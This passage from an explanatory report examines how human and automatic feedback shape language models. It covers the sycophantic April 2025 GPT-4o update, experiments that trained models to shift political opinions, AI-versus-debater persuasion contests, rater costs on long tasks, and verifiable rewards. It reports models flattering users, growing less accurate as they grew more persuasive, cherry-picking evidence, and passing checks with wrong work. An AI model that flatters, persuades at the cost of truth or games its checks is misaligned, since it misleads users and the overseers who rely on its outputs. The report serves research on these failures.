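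Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information on purpose, because human judges can't check long references either. Their paper didn't mention this. The critics did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study.

The measurements of human raters are still valid, since people did approve more of the trained models' wrong answers. But the experiment cannot show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Its reading task tested an extreme case where the reward could depend only on how the argument sounded.

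### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the updated model was too eager to please. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

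The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the buttons contributed.

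A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating costs the developer nothing, unlike a paid comparison, and it comes from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that such ratings favor agreement more than strangers' ratings do, because the person judging the answer shares any misconception in the question.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Results looked good on the standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. That trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it largely measured approval again. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but the company gave more weight to the users' response, which it later called "the wrong call".

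The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over behaviour problems even when the user metrics looked good.

### Approval and persuasion

The GPT-4o update is a fair example of what Barnes had warned that feedback from satisfied customers would produce. But Chatbot Arena's votes, Anthropic's comparisons and ChatGPT's thumb ratings all record whether a person liked an answer, not whether it changed their mind. Agreeing with people can please them without changing their opinions, so rewarding agreement doesn't select for the ability to persuade.

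Confidence is closer to persuasion. In the tone experiment, an authoritative style made workers less likely to notice false statements. The reading and programming study came closer still, because its raters were paid to be right and still believed more wrong answers. But they had no personal stake in those answers, and getting someone to misjudge a short story in three minutes is little evidence that a model could change their politics.

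In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured both how people rated a chatbot's answers and how they judged their own conduct after talking to it. In their live study, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some were given a chatbot that endorsed what they had done about as often as commercial models do, and the rest were given one that did not endorse it. Those with the endorsing chatbot rated its answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

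So the answers people preferred were also associated with a different view of the dispute. The endorsing chatbot probably pushed people in a direction they already leaned, which is easier than reversing an opinion. Because the study compared two chatbots, some of the difference may come from the other one softening people's views.

Approval and influence can also diverge over time. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, describes a month-long trial by the UK's AI Security Institute in which 3,500 people talked to models that sought a personal relationship to varying degrees. People came to want more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Gausen argues that influence has to be measured on people, because the effect of a persuasive-looking text depends on who reads it, what they already thought and how long they are exposed to it. Ratings of single answers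 do not capture these differences between readers or changes over time.

### Paying for better checking

A developer who looks only at ratings can easily miss this fault. It shows up when approval rises but accuracy doesn't, or when the model changes a correct answer because the user doubts it. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked whether it was sure. Looking inside the model may not help. A detector that almost perfectly spotted code from a deliberately sabotaged model did little better than guessing on the programs Wen and colleagues studied.

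Some remedies take little effort. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers, and the reward model then gave truthful answers the higher score more often, though it still fell well short of an ideal judge. Developers can also have the answers rated by people who didn't write the prompts, or rebalance the data to include enough cases where the user is wrong.

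Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. In theory, this stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing as little else as possible. But applying the penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to establish which claims are false.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against AI judges whose instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models trained with those values played down. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, so the result shows that the effect can happen but doesn't show that it is typical.

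Raters need time and knowledge as well as tools to check answers better. The workers in the tone experiment could search the web, and the student programmers could run the code, yet both groups missed many errors. When researchers carefully checked the confident answers, they found about eleven times as many factual errors as the workers had. None of these experiments varied only the time limit, so they don't show how much a few extra minutes would help.

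The price of a proper check is easier to estimate. At $20 an hour, a three-minute judgement costs $1. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so reading it first raises the cost to $6. A panel of three to five people, like those who settled the answers to the reading questions, would cost $18 to $30. Quick ratings are cheap partly because nobody is paid to check whether the answer is true.

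## Training a model to change people's opinions

Ratings measure which answer people like, but training a model to persuade requires measuring whether people's opinions changed. The direct way to do this is to ask them before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, then used the results to make models more persuasive. Their three experiments had 76,977 participants, or 42,357 different people, since some took part in more than one experiment. All were UK adults from Prolific, a website where people do paid surveys.

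### Measuring a change of opinion

Each participant got one of 707 political positions, for example that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. On a scale from 0 to 100, the participant marked whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. They then chatted by text with a language model and answered the same questions again. The model had instructions to win support for the position without revealing that this was its goal.

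A control group chatted about harmless topics such as cats or working from home. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final attitudes, adjusted for their starting attitudes. If support averages 58 after the political chats and 50 after the chats about cats, the effect is 8 percentage points. The control group is needed because people's answers can shift between two surveys for reasons unrelated to the model.

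Participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fixed fee. On average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

The first experiment supplied the training data, 56,283 conversations in all. Hackenburg and colleagues used them to build a reward model in three steps:

1. They cut each conversation into partial ones: the first exchange, the first two, the first three, and so on.
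2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a partial conversation and predict how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. The copy also had to predict the participant's next message, whether they had given the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation afterwards. These extra tasks were there to reduce overfitting.
3. In the later experiments, a chat model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies at every turn. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the winner.

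Dividing each conversation into partial conversations lets the reward model score a single reply, even though participants reported their opinions only at the end. But it doesn't create any new outcomes, because seven partial conversations with the same person all share one final answer.

This procedure is simpler than RLHF because it doesn't change the chat model's weights. The reward model only selects from candidates the chat model writes, so the gain depends on how much those candidates differ. If their scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 20 is 1.87 above it, so writing eight more candidates adds little.

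The team also trained models to imitate persuasive chats. They discarded chats from the weaker models, then predicted each remaining participant's final attitude from their starting attitude, the issue and personal details such as age and political party. They kept the quarter of chats in which the final attitude most exceeded the prediction, and used about 9,000 of them for training.

### What the feedback added

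The reward model worked well on two open models, versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion weights. It added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3, an increase of about one third. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024.

Imitation added 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero. This may be because the selection favored chats with persuadable people as well as persuasive chats. Someone whose opinion shifted more than their age and politics predicted may already have been open to changing their mind, and the model would learn very little from copying its half of that conversation.

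The gains were also small on commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively. The reward model made no measurable difference to them in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third. The weighted average was a gain of 0.63 points over an effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these models write more consistent replies, which gives the reward model less variety to choose from. The reward model also chose only among candidates written under the same instructions, so a version that could switch between, say, telling a story and citing statistics might do better.

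The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. A version of GPT-4o with web search checked 466,769 factual claims from the chats, and its scores closely matched those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample. On the open models, the reward model cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Imitation raised that share by 4.9 points without making the models more persuasive.

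The same trade-off between persuasion and accuracy appeared when the team changed only the instructions. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told just to be as persuasive as possible. But with the facts-and-evidence instructions, only 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, down from 78% with other instructions.

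People are more likely to have been persuaded by the number of claims than by the false ones in particular. When the team told the larger Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model pushed to make more claims probably gets more of them wrong, and the reward didn't discourage this because it measured only the change in opinion.

However, the number of claims doesn't fully explain the reward model's success. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models, which at that rate would account for 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The rest presumably came from which claims the model made or how it presented them.

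### What the conversations cost in time

At nine minutes each, the training conversations took

56,283 × 9 minutes = about 506,500 minutes, or 8,440 hours

This figure leaves out the surveys before and after the conversations. It is nearly four times the 2,160 hours estimated earlier for OpenAI's summarising project, which collected a similar number of labels, because each label here took a whole conversation.

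Still, 8,440 hours is about five years of full-time work for one person, and thousands of people shared it. All three experiments, including the two that tested the trained models, took just over five months in total. The project got a measurable improvement with about one five-hundredth as many chats as the 30 million in Barnes's estimate.

As with ordinary comparisons, the reward model then spread the cost over every later conversation.

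A single conversation provides only a weak training signal, though, because nobody can observe how the participant would have reacted to a different reply, whereas a rater comparing two answers sees both. The reward model must estimate that reaction from thousands of other people who heard other arguments, often about other issues.

### How persuasive the models were already

Barnes predicted that AI would become persuasive early, partly because feedback would be cheap. It was cheap, but the models moved opinion by several points before they had any feedback about persuasion, so feedback can't be the source of most of their skill.

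The clearest evidence comes from ten open models of very different sizes. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned each on the same 100,000 general-purpose chats from a public dataset called Ultrachat, with no ratings and no training in persuasion. The larger models were more persuasive, by 1.83 points for every tenfold increase in the computing used for pre-training. The largest model used about 5,000 times as much computing as the smallest, or 3.7 tenfold increases, so the trend predicts a difference of 6.8 points between them.

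That is almost three times what the reward model added. The reward model made the open models more persuasive by as much as pre-training them with about 18 times the computing would have. Pre-training had supplied more of their persuasiveness, but for a model as large as Llama's 405-billion-weight version, 8,440 hours of conversation takes far fewer resources than that much extra computing.

A language model wrote the Ultrachat conversations, so the models that copied them may have picked up some habits that the earlier model had learned from ratings. But all ten models copied the same data, so this can't easily explain why the larger ones did better. Larger models also have more basic competence. Only 40% of the smallest model's claims were accurate, against 74% of the largest model's, and part of the trend may come from small models failing to write a coherent argument.

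A rough comparison at equal scale also shows no sign that ordinary human ratings made a large difference to persuasion. The averages for the two Llama models imply that the larger one, whose only post-training was in general conversation, had an effect of 8 points or slightly more. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is thought to have used about as much computing, had OpenAI's full post-training, including human feedback, and an effect of 8.6 points. The two figures come from different experiments, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate.

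However, something in post-training can make a large difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points. Compared directly across all conditions of the third experiment, it was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August version, although outside estimates put the two at the same scale. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are both thought to be much larger. The share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower than the August version's.

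OpenAI hasn't explained the difference. The March version came out a month before the sycophantic April update, which added a reward based on thumbs-up buttons, so that reward isn't the cause. The change could have come from human ratings, AI feedback, new written examples or something else. The result shows that post-training affects how persuasive a model is, but not that cheap human ratings do.

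### The argument that practice is too expensive

A contrary argument is that AI will remain bad at influencing people because models get almost no practice at it. They learn about people from text, and from reward models and training tasks built on human judgements. This may teach a model to predict what someone believes or will do next, but not what to say to change that person's beliefs or actions.

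A developer could give a model practice at persuasion by hiring a great many people for it to talk to, or by using a substitute, such as having it persuade other models. According to this argument, good data from people would be extremely expensive, and no substitute is likely to work very well. Even very advanced systems would therefore have poor social skills, unless those skills come with general intelligence. Such systems might still persuade people by other means, such as knowing more than they do.

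The Llama models in the 2025 experiments were persuasive even though their only practice before the reward model was copying general conversation. Giving them practice at persuasion took 8,440 hours, which a university research group can manage.

Much of the effect also didn't depend on social skill in the usual sense. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a single 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The message moved opinion by 6.1 points and conversation added another 2.9, so a text that couldn't respond to the reader produced about two-thirds of the effect. Giving the models personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

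Companies with popular chatbots might not need to hire anyone, because they could search their logs for users who say the model has convinced them. Such users would be few and unrepresentative, and Barnes's doubts about opinions reported straight after a conversation apply to them too.

### Against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested more directly the prediction that models would persuade poorly. They compared commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with people who had strong reasons to do well. In most groups, the best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. Participants chatted with a person or a model without being told which, and reported their opinions before and after. The models were told to argue from information, which had worked best in the 2025 study.

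| Human persuaders | Base pay per hour | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Prolific workers | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a four-round tournament | £24 | The tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | £30 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
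| Professional canvassers | £140 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four were world champions, and they chose the issues. In a day of coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Models are supposed to lack this kind of practice. Afterwards the debaters made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved by about one point, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

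The models' lead over the coached debaters came from speed. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the lead disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 either way.

The limits cut the models' factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by nearly 12 points each, and their ratings of how well they felt understood fell by about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no reliable difference between people and AI. Participants mostly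 could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion.

These results contradict the prediction that AI would be a poor persuader, but they fit the argument's second exception well, because the models won by supplying more information than a person can type. People may still be more skilled at making each claim persuasive. The increase after coaching implies that the debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they tied with slowed-down models that made 12. Each of the debaters' claims therefore seems to have been more persuasive, perhaps because they chose them better or listened more carefully. The experiments covered text chats between strangers that lasted a median of 14 minutes, so they don't test the slower kinds of influence that depend on trust or a shared history.

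The results also raise a problem for the cost explanation. A model gets its store of facts from pre-training and its speed from hardware, and neither requires human raters. If these two advantages account for the models' lead over experts, cheap feedback isn't needed to explain it.

Ratings could still have helped indirectly. A model that learns to write long, detailed answers because raters prefer them also learns to make many claims. The 2026 experiments can't show how much of this tendency came from ratings, because they compared finished products, whose developers don't disclose their training methods.

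### Opinions months later

A month after the first 2025 experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The 2026 study followed up after five to ten months. Among the people who answered again, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

The results for actions were similar. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser who had worked for a firm that fundraised for the charity. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on giving.

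A developer who wanted to train a model for lasting influence would therefore face a much higher bill. The number of people needed to measure an effect with a given relative precision grows with the inverse square of its size. If people's answers are equally noisy both times, measuring 1.9 points as precisely as 12.9 takes

(12.9 / 1.9)² = about 46 times as many conversations

along with a wait of several months for each result. The 1.9 is itself uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.3, so the true multiple could be far from 46. But the claim that good persuasion data is expensive is much more convincing for opinions that last than for answers given a few minutes after a chat.

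The researchers treat even the short-term data as valuable. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow most of the 2026 transcripts to be shared, partly because they contain personal information and partly because someone could train a more persuasive model on transcripts labeled with their effect on opinion.

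## Using human raters on work that takes hours

Judging work takes longer when there is more of it to check. A rater can read a Reddit post and two summaries of it in a couple of minutes, but has to read a whole novel before judging a summary of it. Longer work is also more likely to be specialised, so fewer people are competent to judge it and they charge more. Both effects raise J, the cost of judging.

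### From a passage to a whole book

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged over 100,000 words. They timed raters on both short and long texts.

A rater spent 2.5 minutes reading a passage of about 600 tokens and 1.5 minutes comparing two summaries of it. The team usually showed the rater three summaries of each passage and asked for a comparison of every pair, so one reading was enough for three comparisons. This reduced the average to 1.8 minutes per comparison.

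Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours, and summarizing it took at least another hour. Wu and colleagues say this is over 50 times as long as one of their ordinary tasks, which is consistent with the 10 to 15 minutes that raters generally needed to write a short summary or make a set of three comparisons. Thirteen hours is more than 430 times as long as a single passage comparison took.

The earlier budget of $33,300, or 1,667 hours at $20 an hour, buys very different amounts of data at the two lengths:

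| Label | Rater's time | Labels for $33,300 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two passage summaries, three per reading | 1.8 minutes | 55,600 |
| Written summary of a passage | 6.5 minutes | 15,400 |
| Comparison of two book summaries, three per reading | At least 4 hours | 417 at most |
| Written summary of a book | At least 13 hours | 128 at most |

A reward model would still learn something from a few hundred comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues found that accuracy rose by about 1.1 percentage points each time the number of comparisons doubled. If that held for such small datasets, going from 55,600 comparisons to 417 would lower accuracy by about 8 points. That is a large loss, because guessing is right half the time and people agree with each other only about three-quarters of the time.

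### Splitting the book

Wu and colleagues avoided whole-book comparisons in training by turning each book into many small summarising tasks:

1. A program cuts the book into passages, about 200 on average.
2. The model summarises each passage, with its summaries of earlier passages as context.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries into a new text, and the model summarises that.
4. The process repeats until one summary is left, usually after two more rounds.

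Raters compared summaries at every level, but checked each one only against the text it directly summarised, which was never more than a few pages. The reward also applied to one summary at a time, so nobody had to work out which of 200 passage summaries had caused an error in the final one. The text had to be split for the model as well as for the raters, because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once.

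Testing the finished summaries still required people who had read the books. Two raters read each of 40 popular books from 2020, each wrote a summary, and then they scored the other summaries. At 13 hours per person per book, that comes to about 1,040 hours, over 60% of the budget above. The raters agreed nearly 80% of the time about which model-written summary was better. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but its average score was well below the average for human summaries.

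Splitting the text caused some of the faults. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model was given only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. The first step can also omit a detail that becomes important later, as in a mystery, or a slow build-up of resentment if each sign of it is too minor to mention.

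Errors also accumulate. Raters checked a summary only against the summaries below it, so a faithful summary of a mistake could get full marks. Whole-book scores were lower than those for any of the separate tasks. Training on every level of the book worked no better than training on the first 10 to 13 passages and the summary that joins them, and the largest model got worse in its last round. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation, though they found that raters agreed less when working from incoherent summaries.

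Books are also unusually easy to split, because a program can cut them at chapter breaks and every piece is the same kind of task. In many other jobs, the parts depend on each other much more, and the team left open which of those jobs could be split this way.

### Judging the answer but not the research

Raters can also save time by judging only the end product. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) took this approach with an early browsing agent, a version of GPT-3 trained to research questions on the web. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model typed commands to search, follow links, scroll and save quotations. After as many as 100 actions, it wrote a paragraph-length answer that cited the quotations.

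GPT-3 didn't know the commands, so contractors first demonstrated them by answering questions in the same browser. They then compared pairs of the model's answers. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10:

6,209 demonstrations × 15 minutes = about 1,550 hours

21,548 comparisons × 10 minutes = about 3,590 hours

At $20 an hour, the total cost is about $103,000. The comparisons alone took about two-thirds longer than the estimated time for Stiennon and colleagues' project, which collected three times as many comparisons.

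The 56 contractors usually had at least an undergraduate degree and had passed a paid trial lasting a few hours. Five of them supplied about half the data. The contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, about the same rates as for summaries of Reddit posts.

Raters saw each answer and its quotations, but did not judge the browsing. They decided whether each claim was either common knowledge or supported by a reliable reference. Nakano and colleagues didn't require them to research the facts independently, which would have been "difficult and subjective". In the full procedure, raters also rated the sources and marked up individual claims, but training used only their final judgment of which answer was better.

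This kept the judging time at about ten minutes however many pages the model had visited. The team had the largest model answer each question 64 times and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred these answers to the contractors' own 56% of the time, and to single answers from the same model trained only by imitation 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the reward model helped less, producing answers that raters preferred to the imitation-only model's 58% of the time. Ratings could therefore improve an agent as early as 2021, although this agent had learned to browse from demonstrations and its task took a person only about 15 minutes.

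The weakness of this approach is that the model chooses the evidence, so a rater who sees three quotations supporting a claim doesn't see any pages that contradict it. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure encourages the model to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing. They saw early signs of this in the model's tendency to accept a question's assumptions.

### When the rater has to be an expert

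Some results take a professional to judge. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience and based on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's documents, spreadsheets or slides with a human expert's, without being told which was which.

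A grader's first judgement on a task took 109 minutes on average. Patwardhan and colleagues value that time at $86, based on median wages for each occupation. That probably understates what graders this experienced would cost. At that rate, $33,300 buys 387 judgements.

To score one model, the team had three graders judge each of three attempts at all 220 tasks, for 1,980 gradings. At one hour each, which is less than the reported average, testing one model takes 1,980 hours of grading. The graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement.

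AI-written research reports are also slow to judge. In *DEER* (2025), experts in each report's subject took 1.5 hours on average to evaluate it. *ReportLogic* (2026) paid annotators about $28 for each comparison of two reports and collected three judgements per pair, so each pair cost about $84. Even experts agreed only 55% of the time when they ranked reports for *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026).

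Checking individual facts can be just as unreliable. In *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level experts checked claims in reports that answered questions they had asked about their own fields. They knew that full pay depended on passing hidden tests, but they judged only 60.8% of the claims with known answers correctly.

Raters agree much more when the questions are narrower. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), PhD-level annotators made 3,695 checks on 12 reports and agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.841 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But they only had to decide whether a report contained the required content, without using outside knowledge. Splitting a judgement into small questions probably helps, but part of this gain comes from not having to decide whether the content is true.

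### When checking is faster than doing

People can often recognise good work that would take them much longer to produce, so long tasks are not always expensive to judge.

Freelance work is the best case for this view. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 240 projects, including animations, floor plans and web games. Human professionals had spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project, but evaluators needed only 11.4 minutes to decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

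In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had agents rebuild the experiments in 20 published machine-learning papers from scratch. Rebuilding one paper's experiments takes a human expert at least several days, and grading one attempt could take tens of hours.

| Work | Time to do it | Time to judge it | Judging as a share of doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance project (Mazeika and colleagues) | 28.9 hours | 11.4 minutes | 0.7% |
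| Professional task (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 6.7 hours | 1.8 hours | 27% |
| Passage summary, including reading (Wu and colleagues) | 6.5 minutes | 4 minutes for a pair | 62% |
| Web-researched answer (Nakano and colleagues) | 15 minutes | 10 minutes for a pair | 67% |
| Book summary (Wu and colleagues) | Over 13 hours | Over 12 hours | About 92% |
| Rebuilding a paper's experiments (Starace and colleagues) | Several days or more | Tens of hours | Possibly close to 100% |

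However long the task, rating it takes a small share of the time the work took when the faults are visible in the product, and a large share when the rater has to read the same source as the writer or repeat the experiments.

Several things made the freelance projects easier to evaluate. Evaluators could compare the AI's work with a finished professional version. Many of the faults were obvious. About 36% of the AI deliverables were incomplete, 18% had corrupted files, and some videos lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. Mazeika and colleagues had also left out work that was hard to evaluate on their web platform, such as back-end software.

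The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this isn't good evidence that they could recognise good work. Even the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, and two people who each accepted 2.5% at random would agree 95% of the time. When evaluators instead judged which of two AI versions was closer to acceptable, with the option of calling them equally close, they took 17.4 minutes and agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They rarely chose opposite winners.

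Quick rejections are also of little use for training without some successes to compare them with. At a 2.5% success rate, a developer would have to judge 40 attempts to find one success. Even with one evaluator per attempt, instead of the three that Mazeika and colleagues used, the judging would take 7.6 hours.

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best score has since risen to 16.1%, in about eight months. If each judgement still takes 11.4 minutes, the judging time per success falls to about 71 minutes. Human evaluators still judge every deliverable, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex, and suggest that more experienced evaluators and longer evaluations could compensate. Both would raise the cost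 of each judgement.

To deal with slow grading, Starace and colleagues split it into 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements across the 20 papers, about 416 per paper, each narrow enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. A language model can check all the requirements for one attempt for about $66. But writing each paper's list, with help from one of its original authors, took several weeks. That work belongs to M in the cost formula, so it can be spread across every later attempt at the same paper.

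## Replacing the rater with a program on short tasks

Writing a list of requirements for one research paper takes weeks, but some tasks already come with a marking scheme. The organisers of a mathematics competition, for example, need an answer key for their own use. A developer can have a model attempt each problem many times and mark the attempts against the key with a few lines of code. This gives a *verifiable reward*, which a program computes by comparing an answer with a known result or by running tests, without a rater or a reward model.

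### One problem from prompt to reward

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model with such rewards. One of their training examples is a problem about positive numbers a₁ to aₙ that add up to 17. Sₙ is the smallest possible value of

√(1² + a₁²) + √(3² + a₂²) + … + √((2n − 1)² + aₙ²)

and the model has to find the only n for which Sₙ is a whole number.

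By Pythagoras's theorem, each square root is the length of a sloping line that goes up by an odd number and across by one of the a's. Placed end to end, the lines make a path that goes 17 across and 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1) = n² up. The shortest such path is straight, so Sₙ = √(n⁴ + 17²). If this equals a whole number m, then (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289. The only two different whole numbers that multiply to 289 are 1 and 289, so 2n² = 288 and n = 12.

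The grader needs only the 12. With DeepSeek's settings, training on this problem would go as follows:

1. The prompt states the problem and asks the model to reason first, then put its final answer in a box.
2. The model makes 16 attempts, each up to tens of thousands of tokens long.
3. A program reads the number in each box. An attempt earns 1 if the number is 12 and 0 if it isn't.
4. The training program updates the weights. If six attempts are right, the textbook formula gives each of them a push of +0.625 and each wrong one a push of −0.375.

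The check does not cover the reasoning, so an attempt that reaches 12 through bad algebra earns full marks. Lucky guesses are rare when the answer could be any whole number. But 22,000 of DeepSeek's questions were multiple-choice science problems with four to eight options, where a blind guess is right 12.5% to 25% of the time.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that without a reward model, there are no reward-model errors to exploit, and treats wrong solutions that pass the check as the method's one remaining weakness. This weakness can be serious, as Wen and colleagues found when they rewarded programs for passing two easy tests.

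### What a check costs

DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero, using only rewards from automatic checks. Each training step covered 32 problems, and there were 10,400 steps:

32 × 16 × 10,400 = about 5.3 million attempts

Suppose comparing an answer with the key takes a hundredth of a second, running a short program's tests takes ten seconds, and a processor costs 5 cents an hour. The rater works at the speed and wage used earlier.

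| Judge | Time per attempt | Cost per attempt | Cost of 5.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0.01 seconds | $0.00000014 | $0.74 |
| Tests for a short program | 10 seconds | $0.00014 | $740 |
| Rater | 2 minutes | $0.67 | $3.5 million |

The last row makes the saving look larger than it is, because a reward model built from $33,300 of comparisons could score all 5.3 million attempts for about 0.6 cents each. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), verifiable rewards remove the cost of collecting those comparisons and the need to train a reward model. That is useful, but judging would have been a minor expense either way, because R1-Zero's computing cost $202,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, or 3.8 cents per attempt.

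More importantly, the developer can train for much longer, because an answer key is as accurate after ten thousand steps as it was at the start. With a reward model, quality eventually falls while the scores keep rising, as Stiennon and colleagues found with summaries. Guo and colleagues avoided reward models on reasoning problems for this reason, and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process.

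### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The idea was several years old by then. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, includes CodeRL, a 2022 system that learned from running the programs it wrote. Large gains in general-purpose models came later.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. On the programming-contest site Codeforces, GPT-4o's Elo rating was 808 and o1's was 1,673. People who compared an early version of o1 with GPT-4o strongly preferred o1 for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. The announcement did not explain how OpenAI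 scored the model's attempts during training, so o1 is only indirect evidence about verifiable rewards.

*Tulu 3*, published by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI in November 2024, named the method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards." The researchers kept the usual RLHF procedure but replaced the reward model with a function that returns 10 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They needed about 30,000 prompts. Half came from two existing sets of mathematics problems with answers, and the rest were instructions whose constraints a program could check. Adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward made the results noisier.

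The gains were small. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on school-level word problems and from 42.0% to 43.7% on harder ones. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on the word problems, where it had little room to improve. The smaller model's run took 65 hours on eight GPUs, which would cost about $1,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, although DeepSeek had given it no worked examples to imitate after pre-training. Its attempts also grew longer, and it increasingly went back over its own work, using words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" five to seven times as often.

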